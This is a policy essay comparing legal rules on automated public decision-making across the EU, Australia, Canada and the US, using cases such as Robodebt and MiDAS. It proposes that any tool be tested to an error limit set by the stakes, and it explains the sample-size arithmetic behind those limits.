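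Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already prohibits, in general, decisions with legal or similarly significant effects made by a machine alone, unless a law with suitable safeguards, a contract or the person's explicit consent permits them. It covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) traces how the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. So a benefits agency could not avoid Article 22 simply by having a clerk sign off whatever the program produced.

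The Dutch data protection authority's guidance is that officials should consider all relevant factors, not only the data the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An official who followed this in a case like Robodebt would have had to look for the fortnightly payslips. The guidance does not require the tool to have the facts, as long as somebody does. The authority can fine public bodies, as it did in the benefits case.

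Much still depends on what counts as "meaningful" review in an office with a backlog. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws specify too little about the quality of oversight and how the overseers fit into an organisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, has tried to fill part of this gap with a checklist (EDPS, 2026). It recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. It ties the standard of review to the risk, but not the standard of accuracy for the tool.

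### Australia: a disclosure rule first

In November 2023 the Australian government accepted the royal commission's recommendations that it consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Three years after the government's response, Australia appears to have no general law on automated decisions and no body with the specific job of auditing them. The Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the courts still have their ordinary powers.

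Agencies have broad permission to automate. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make any decision the head could make, and the result legally counts as the head's own. This provision sets no condition on the program's accuracy or on the information it receives.

The first general rule to take effect is an amendment to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decision involved. The duty covers programs that apply fixed rules, so it would have applied to Robodebt. Human Services would have had to disclose that a program used employers'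 income figures to help decide debts, but not that the program averaged those figures, and it would not have had to show that averaging worked.

Australian federal agencies follow a policy on the responsible use of AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency introduced in 2024 and has since extended to require impact assessments for some uses. The policy uses an international definition of AI, under which a system infers from its input how to generate an output. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, the scheme that prompted the reforms, because that program simply divided annual income by 26.

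The strongest protection in Australia is still the substantive law on debts. The 2019 court declaration in Deanna Amato's case requires an agency to have the facts its decision depends on, but it settled the law for only one kind of decision.

### Which of the six systems the rules would cover

Australia's disclosure duty would probably cover all the systems that make or help to make decisions about individuals, but it does not restrict them. For the three sets of rules with wider requirements, coverage depends on the kind of system:

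| System | Canadian directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Arguable | No, fixed rules | No, fixed rules |
| MiDAS | Yes | No, fixed rules | No, fixed rules |
| Dutch benefits model | Yes, unless the tax agency ran it | Yes | Probably |
| Veterans Affairs script | Doubtful | Only if it was a principal basis for cancellations | No |
| Asylum summaries | Yes | Doubtful | Listed use, but a possible exemption |
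| Smart Check | Yes | Yes, apart from a limited pilot | Probably |

The Canadian directive and the American memorandum bind only federal bodies, so neither would apply to a state agency like Michigan's or a city like Amsterdam, whatever software it used.

OMB excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the AI Act's preamble excludes them in similar terms. This spares governments from fully assessing thousands of programs that calculate taxes and pensions according to published rules, which would take a great deal of work for little benefit. But the exclusion depends on how a program was made, not on what it decides. Neither set of rules would cover MiDAS, even though it made findings of fraud. A simple statistical model that chose the same people for an interview would be covered, because OMB includes even the simplest learned systems.

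Canada avoids this problem by defining systems by their effect on human judgement. MiDAS replaced an official's judgement about whether someone had lied, so it would clearly be covered, and a system with penalties as high as Michigan's would probably reach level III, where an official must make the final decision. Robodebt is less certain because the scope guide exempts programs that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria set out in law. Human Services would have made the first assessment of its own system, and could have called averaging a calculation. The better answer is that Robodebt would be covered, because it replaced the officers who used to judge whether an average was acceptable evidence of fortnightly income.

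Canada also exempts its tax agency from the directive by statute. That agency pays the country's main child benefit, and the Dutch benefits agency was likewise part of the tax authority while it used the risk model. A Canadian copy of the Dutch model could therefore be exempt because the tax agency ran it.

The Veterans Affairs script shows how a claim of human review can put a tool outside the rules. OMB does not presume that contract review is high-impact, and the department maintains that staff made the decisions. If the script's answers were not a principal basis for those decisions, the minimum practices would not apply, even though losing a contract for patient lifts could affect safety. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include reviewing suppliers' contracts.

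The asylum summaries almost exactly match one of the Canadian guide's examples, a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. Under the AI Act, a provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, as long as it does not profile people. A provider could plausibly make this argument about a summary tool. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it makes the initial judgement itself.

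Even if these rules had covered the summary tool, they would not necessarily have stopped it. A Canadian department would have had to publish an impact assessment and probably obtain an expert review, and at level III an official would have had to make the final decision, as British officials already do. The department would also have had to check that the interview transcripts were relevant, accurate and up to date, but they mostly were, and the facts were lost in the summaries. It could have reported a 9% failure rate in full and still launched the tool, because the Canadian directive sets no maximum failure rate. M-25-21 sets none either, and the AI Act leaves it to the provider to propose what accuracy is appropriate.

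## A requirement that tools match the stakes

What these rules lack is a limit: a measured error rate above which an agency may not use a tool. A matching requirement would set one. An agency could use a tool for a decision only after tests had shown that it was good enough for that decision's stakes. No government has adopted such a rule in this form. The version here is a proposal, and each part answers a failure in the six cases:

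1. List the facts that the law, or the purpose of the decision, makes decisive.
2. Check that each fact reaches the tool complete, current and at the right level of detail.
3. If a fact is missing, obtain it or pass the case to an official. Never infer it against the person.
4. Test the whole process, including the officials who use the tool, on past files that experienced staff have decided with care.
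5. Fix the permitted error rate in advance, according to how severe the harm is, how easily the agency can reverse it and how many people the tool will reach.
6. Test again when the model, the data or the law changes.
7. Audit decisions chosen at random, not only those that people appeal, and stop using the tool when errors pass a fixed rate.

Parts of this requirement are old. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that American agencies were letting programs settle benefit cases without adequate hearings for individuals or public consultation on the rules. Programmers had altered the rules while turning them into code. An error in Colorado's system imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in breach of federal and state law. Citron wanted every system to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and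 to pass tests before agencies used it.

The matching requirement takes its burden of proof from *Against Predictive Optimization*. The paper's 2023 draft presumed that a system is illegitimate if it predicts what people will do and acts on the prediction, so whoever deploys one has to justify it. The matching requirement extends that burden to every kind of tool. The paper's definition leaves out hand-written rules, which made up nearly all of Robodebt and MiDAS.

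### Following the facts to the tool

For Robodebt, the main entry on the list would have been the person's income in each fortnight on benefit. For MiDAS, the entries would have been weekly earnings, what the claimant had told the agency, and whether any false statement was deliberate. A lawyer from outside the programme should sign the list, and the agency should publish it. Under that rule, Human Services would have had to explain publicly how an employer's yearly total could show a person's income in a given fortnight.

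Citron advises leaving decisions to people when they cannot be reduced to a list. Programs suit cases in which consistency matters more than judgement. Where a law provides that an official "may" act, or lets people plead unusual circumstances, no programmer can write the answer in advance. Discretion could let prejudice back in, as Amsterdam's figures on its caseworkers suggest. To counter this, Citron proposes software that lists the relevant factors and requires officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

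An agency can measure how much of a decision is discretionary by having two experienced officials decide the same cases separately, with the full file. If they disagree about one case in ten, no test can show that a tool is right 99% of the time, because the disputed cases have no agreed right answer. The tool can still assemble the material. In a review of a hospital contract, it could list what the supplier does and how many technicians the hospital employs, but whether the service is worth its price remains a judgement.

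*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, cites a majority ruling by Australia's Full Federal Court that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because an authorised officer has to reach the conclusion through a mental process. Under Australian social security law, a program's output counts as the department head's own decision, which avoids this problem.

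Once the list exists, someone has to trace each fact from its source to the tool, which is dull but cheap. An employee who faxed ten test forms to Michigan's agency and then looked for them in MiDAS would have found that the program could not read the archive. Printing the text that the Veterans Affairs script sent to the model would have shown that long contracts were cut off after about six pages. The check should also cover contact details, because in both Australia and Michigan letters went to addresses that people had left years before.

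A program that is not allowed to guess needs somewhere to send incomplete cases. Australia's compliance officers used to handle these cases by getting records from employers, so a person's failure to answer letters did not decide the outcome. If the agency cannot get the records and the person still refuses to cooperate after a reminder, an official could suspend future payments where the law allows it. This would penalise the refusal without treating silence as proof of what the person earned.

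When a model decides which cases are doubtful, the number it flags can depend heavily on how the task is set up. *Beyond accuracy* tested a version of this with GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's tools, which sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight setups, all about equally accurate. A rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of the answers under one setup and 41% under another. Part of that gap is an artefact, because in some setups the score came from a point before the model's final answer. Still, ordinary code that looks for an empty field avoids this problem, and it would have caught the contract for ceiling lifts.

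### Testing with the officials included

To test a tool, an agency needs files for which it knows the right answer. It cannot rely on recorded outcomes for this. Dutch officials had marked applications as incorrect after parents failed to reply, and Amsterdam's 3,400 investigations covered only people whom staff already suspected. The agency should draw ordinary files at random and have two experienced officials decide each one separately, with the time and authority to obtain any missing information. A third official settles disagreements. The staff who would use the tool then decide the same files with its help, at their normal pace, and the agency compares their decisions with the officials' answers.

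Randomly chosen files contain few unusual cases, so tests should also include invented ones. Citron proposed that independent policy experts write expected and unexpected scenarios and the correct outcome for each. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a 2025 framework by British government testers, gives an example. If a benefit requires an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, the test cases should include someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000.

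The experts need to be independent of the program's designers. If Robodebt's designers had written the expected answers, they would have divided yearly income by 26, as the program did, and it would have passed every test. An expert working from the statute would have included the man who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and the program would have failed.

A supplier's figures cannot replace a local test. In 2017 Epic, an American health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* recounts that Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not, so a coin toss gets 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. General benchmarks cannot replace a local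 test either. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns that excellent benchmark results do not amount to institutional reliability, since leading systems still fail at some tasks that look easy.

Testing the tool without its users also measures the wrong thing, because the decision a claimant receives depends partly on what an official does with the output. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), more than 30 researchers including all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, begin by observing that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. The Home Office could have deliberately left a few details out of its summaries to see which officials noticed.

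Language models also need to be checked by running the same file several times. In *Beyond accuracy*, GPT-4o's answers to 5.4% of the questions varied across five identical runs. Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right. On 191 questions, all eight setups agreed with one another but not with the human coders, though the coders may have been wrong in some of those cases.

### How many errors to allow

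Engineers who design protective equipment for industrial plants already work with graded limits. Suppose a valve has to close when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Under the international standard IEC 61508, assessors estimate the risk without the valve and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. The difference determines the valve's safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For equipment that acts only occasionally, level 1 means the equipment must fail less than once in every ten times it is needed. Each further level divides that limit by ten, so at level 4 it must fail less than once in every 10,000 times.

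The car industry grades each hazard by how bad the injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. These criteria apply fairly well to public decisions, if the third becomes whether a claimant could get a wrong decision reversed before it does damage.

The valve's assessors also measure the danger before they count any protection, whereas Canada's assessment lets a department take 15% off its risk score for its precautions. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for authorising AI systems, takes the valve assessors' approach, though nobody has yet tested it in practice. It treats any irreversible consequence as a high one, even if a safeguard exists, and credits a safeguard only when evidence shows that it works under realistic failure. By that standard, a department would get no credit for promising human review until a test had included the reviewers.

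Unlike a valve, which may fail one day and work the next, an averaging rule is wrong from the start for everybody with irregular pay. Nobody can calculate the tolerable number of false fraud findings from physics, either. Setting that number is a political choice, so a parliament or minister should make it publicly, before the tests begin and after hearing from people who depend on the benefit. Citron suggested review boards for automated systems and pointed to Denver, where welfare recipients sat on the city's welfare reform board.

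The limits in this table are examples of what such a body might choose:

| What a wrong output leads to | Permitted error rate | Random cases needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An official examines or investigates someone needlessly | Lower than with the present way of selecting cases | Depends on the comparison |
| The agency grants something it should have refused | 5% | 60 |
| A debt or refusal that the agency can fully undo | 1% | 300 |
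| A finding of dishonesty, loss of the money someone lives on, or refusal of asylum | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The more cases a tool will handle, the lower its error limit should be. Human Services planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments. If every review had ended in a debt, an error rate of 1% would have meant about 8,700 false debts. A simple rule would hold any tool meant for more than 100,000 cases to the next stricter limit, here 0.1%, which would have reduced the false debts to about 870.

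An agency that cannot meet a limit can lower the stakes instead. If Michigan had withheld the penalty until an official interviewed the claimant, its false finding against Patti Jo Cahoo would have put US$7,095 in dispute instead of US$35,475.

Britain already matches its testing to the stakes to some extent. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the government's digital office, CDDO, introduced a framework that requires exhaustive testing of systems that could endanger lives or make legal determinations about individuals. The framework covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI, but it lets departments set their own targets. *Beyond accuracy* also found a British testing guide that gives, as an example, a threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being acceptable to reviewers. The Home Office's pilot summaries, 91% of which passed, would have easily met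 that threshold.

Officials might not meet these limits either. In the year to March 2025, reviewers found only 51% of British asylum decisions satisfactory, and *Against Predictive Optimization* concedes that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. An agency should test officials on the same files as the tool. Suppose officials are wrong in 10% of cases when working alone and 4% when using the tool, and the limit is 1%. Banning the tool would lead to six more wrong decisions in every hundred. Allowing it for a fixed period would be better, on condition that the agency publishes both error rates and takes no money from anyone until an official has reconsidered the case.

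A program can do more harm than officials with the same error rate, though, because it makes the same mistake about everyone in the same circumstances. A casual worker could get a false debt from it every year, whereas someone wronged by one official may do better with the next, since different officials make different mistakes.

### What a clean sample proves

The numbers of cases in the table come from a short calculation. If a process is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases drawn at random contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency wants the largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a clean sample, and the usual convention counts anything with less than a 5% chance as implausible. So it solves:

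(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below that figure. A claim of "under 1%" therefore needs about 300 cases without an error (299 exactly), and "under 0.1%" needs about 3,000 (2,995 exactly).

If the sample contains errors, the agency needs more cases to support the same claim:

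| Errors found | Cases needed for "under 1%" | Cases needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Specialists in drug safety use the same rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can also apply it to subgroups such as women or older patients. In a benefits system, if a sample of 300 cases with no errors includes only 30 casual workers, it shows that the error rate for casual workers is below about 10%, a much weaker result than for the full sample.

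The sample also has to come from the decisions that hurt people. In the earlier example, a fraud tool was 95% accurate overall, but about 85% of the people it flagged were innocent. A sample of all claimants would have hidden that.

Checkers must also look hard enough for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before concluding anything from a count of zero. Illingworth reported that British checkers could not fail a summary solely for leaving out important facts. If so, 300 clean summaries would be no evidence about omissions.

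A test needs many cases to clear a good tool but very few to expose a bad one. A random sample of 20 of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings would have included about 17 that the state later reversed. Human Services put 2,600 people through its 2015 pilot, nearly enough for the strictest limit in the table, but it counted replies and did not check whether the debts were correct.

If two officials each spent two hours on every file, 3,000 files would take 12,000 hours, or about three months' work for 30 people. Human Services could have managed this, since its officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year.

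Delay also harms people, and three months is a long time for someone without an income. In the asylum case, though, the loss from waiting would have been modest. If the summaries had saved 23 minutes on each of the roughly 58,500 cases waiting in October 2025, they would have saved about 22,400 hours in total, or a year's work for about 14 officials.

Disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs are a harder case, because the average claim takes 130 days and automation can shorten that wait considerably. The permitted error rate depends on the consequences of an error, so the department could let a program approve clear claims after a fairly small test and send all the others to staff. Amsterdam's form for self-employed people already works like this. A claimant granted too much could later face a debt, but the department could agree not to reclaim money it paid through its own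 mistake.

### Keeping the tests honest

An agency that wants to keep a tool will be tempted to choose a test that favors it, most easily by leaving out awkward cases. *Beyond accuracy* found that GPT-4o's accuracy in one setup rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when the score counted only questions on which all eight setups agreed, although no answers had changed. Counting every excluded case as an error removes the incentive to leave cases out.

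Repeating the test until it goes well is harder to spot. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of handling 300 random cases without a mistake. An agency that ran the test on 14 separate samples and reported only the best one would have about an even chance of a pass. It should therefore register each test with an outside body before starting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for a related problem, in which testers keep a running upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure they have not yet seen and can stop as soon as it falls below a limit chosen in advance. The bound accounts for testers watching the results as they come in.

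Suppliers can also build a program to pass known test cases. Citron suggested keeping the cases confidential, adding to them constantly, and stating in the contract that the agency may reject a system that fails. Contractors who bid on price rarely budget for testing, so a requirement that applies to every bidder also protects careful bidders from being underbid.

A requirement that tools match the stakes won't work if the agency controls what the tester sees, as Australian officials did during the Ombudsman's inquiry into Robodebt. An outside tester should draw the files directly from the agency's records, and the agency should need the tester's signature to use the tool. *Beyond accuracy* proposes a short record of the tested version, the exclusions, relevant changes in individual answers and the events that would trigger action, but does not test whether such records help. Publishing one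 would still have made it awkward for the Home Office to drop the specialist check without explanation.

### Changes and random audits after launch

A test result applies to the tool as it was when tested, including its instructions. Across the eight setups in *Beyond accuracy*, accuracy varied only between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different answers depending on the setup. Lavingia was in effect using a new tool when he rewrote his instructions to make the model flag more contracts.

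The model can also change while its name stays the same. The study's repeated runs used a general model name and took place five months after the main experiment, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the setups rather than from changes to the model. Contracts should therefore specify dated versions.

A tool also needs a new test when it is used in a new place. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to release before trial. *Against Predictive Optimization* reports that in some places violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its cut-offs led courts to detain too many people. Any state that bought software descended from MiDAS would have needed its own test for the same reason.

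Constant retesting might discourage agencies from replacing old models, which would repeat the problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs. But the agency has to do the expensive part, deciding the files, only once until the law changes or the files become dated. Running a new model over 3,000 saved files of 500 pages each would cost about US$4,800 at the price quoted earlier, plus a charge for the answers. Srivastava would give each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. For example, if a new model produces the same kind of summary on the same screen, the agency might repeat the test with officials on a smaller sample.

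Random audits catch errors that the tests missed. Suppose the limit is a 1% error rate, and auditors re-decide 100 adverse decisions a month and stop the tool if they find five or more errors. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, they would stop it needlessly about once in 25 years. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they would probably stop it in the first month and would have a 92% chance of stopping it within three. The Home Office checked about 50 summaries a month. If 15% were unfit, the same five-error rule would almost certainly have stopped the tool within two months.

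Appeals still matter, because a single case can expose a flaw that affects thousands. American courts decide how much procedure to require partly by weighing its benefits against its burdens, and Citron argued that they should count the benefit to everyone a correction would help. Australia instead applied tribunal rulings against averaging only to the person who had appealed.

### The six cases under the requirement

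Applied to the six cases, the requirement would have stopped or delayed every tool in the form in which the agency used it.

| Case | Where it would have failed | What could have continued | What the requirement would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Before launch, for lack of fortnightly income | Choosing files for officers to investigate | Little |
| MiDAS | Before launch, for lack of weekly earnings and evidence of intent | Cross-matching wages to find possible overpayments | The fourfold penalty on people correctly found to have lied |
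| Dutch model | At its launch after four days, for lack of a test of the whole process | Selection that beat random checks, with reasons for officials | Repayment of whole awards over small mistakes |
| Veterans Affairs script | On its first run, because it cut off the contracts | A rough list based on complete contracts and tested against contract managers | Cancellations that came before the script |
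| Asylum summaries | At the April 2026 rollout, for lack of a large enough test | Summaries that a specialist had checked | Errors that officials make without a tool |
| Smart Check | In its pilot, as happened | Nothing until the city had random checks to learn from | Bias among caseworkers |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the requirement was designed around these failures. A fairer test is whether the requirement would block tools that work. The child protection score that Grimon and Mills studied would pass, since their trial evaluated it together with the social workers who used it. Australia's data matching before 2015 would probably pass too, because officers established the facts before anyone owed money.

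At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the requirement would have prevented little of the known damage. The department announced its largest cancellations before Lavingia arrived, after hurried reviews by its staff, which a rule about tools would not have covered. Robodebt is much stronger evidence for the requirement, because the false debts came directly from the missing facts.

The Dutch case shows the most serious gap in the requirement, which takes the law as given. The project page of *Against Predictive Optimization* describes an algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. That puts too much blame on the model, which had selected at most about three in ten of the recognised victims. Testers would have applied the rules as officials then understood them, so they would have counted as correct both the model's flag on a parent who was €100 short and the official's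 demand that the parent repay the whole award.

An unlawful policy is somewhat easier to catch. In the earlier example of a ministry that refuses a benefit to everyone born abroad, the person who lists the facts the statute requires will not find birthplace among them. But lawyers can give the advice a government wants, as the 2017 advice in favour of averaging showed. Publishing the list would at least let other lawyers object.

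A tool can also be accurate and lawful but still objectionable. *Against Predictive Optimization* imagines a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score, expecting 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more licences. Accidents fall at first, but the score favours wealthy neighbourhoods, and teenagers it rejects cannot find out why. The Participation Council's objection to Smart Check did not depend on the model's accuracy either. In 2019, before the city had spent €500,000, Amsterdam's elected councillors could have held the kind of discussion that Coston and colleagues recommend.
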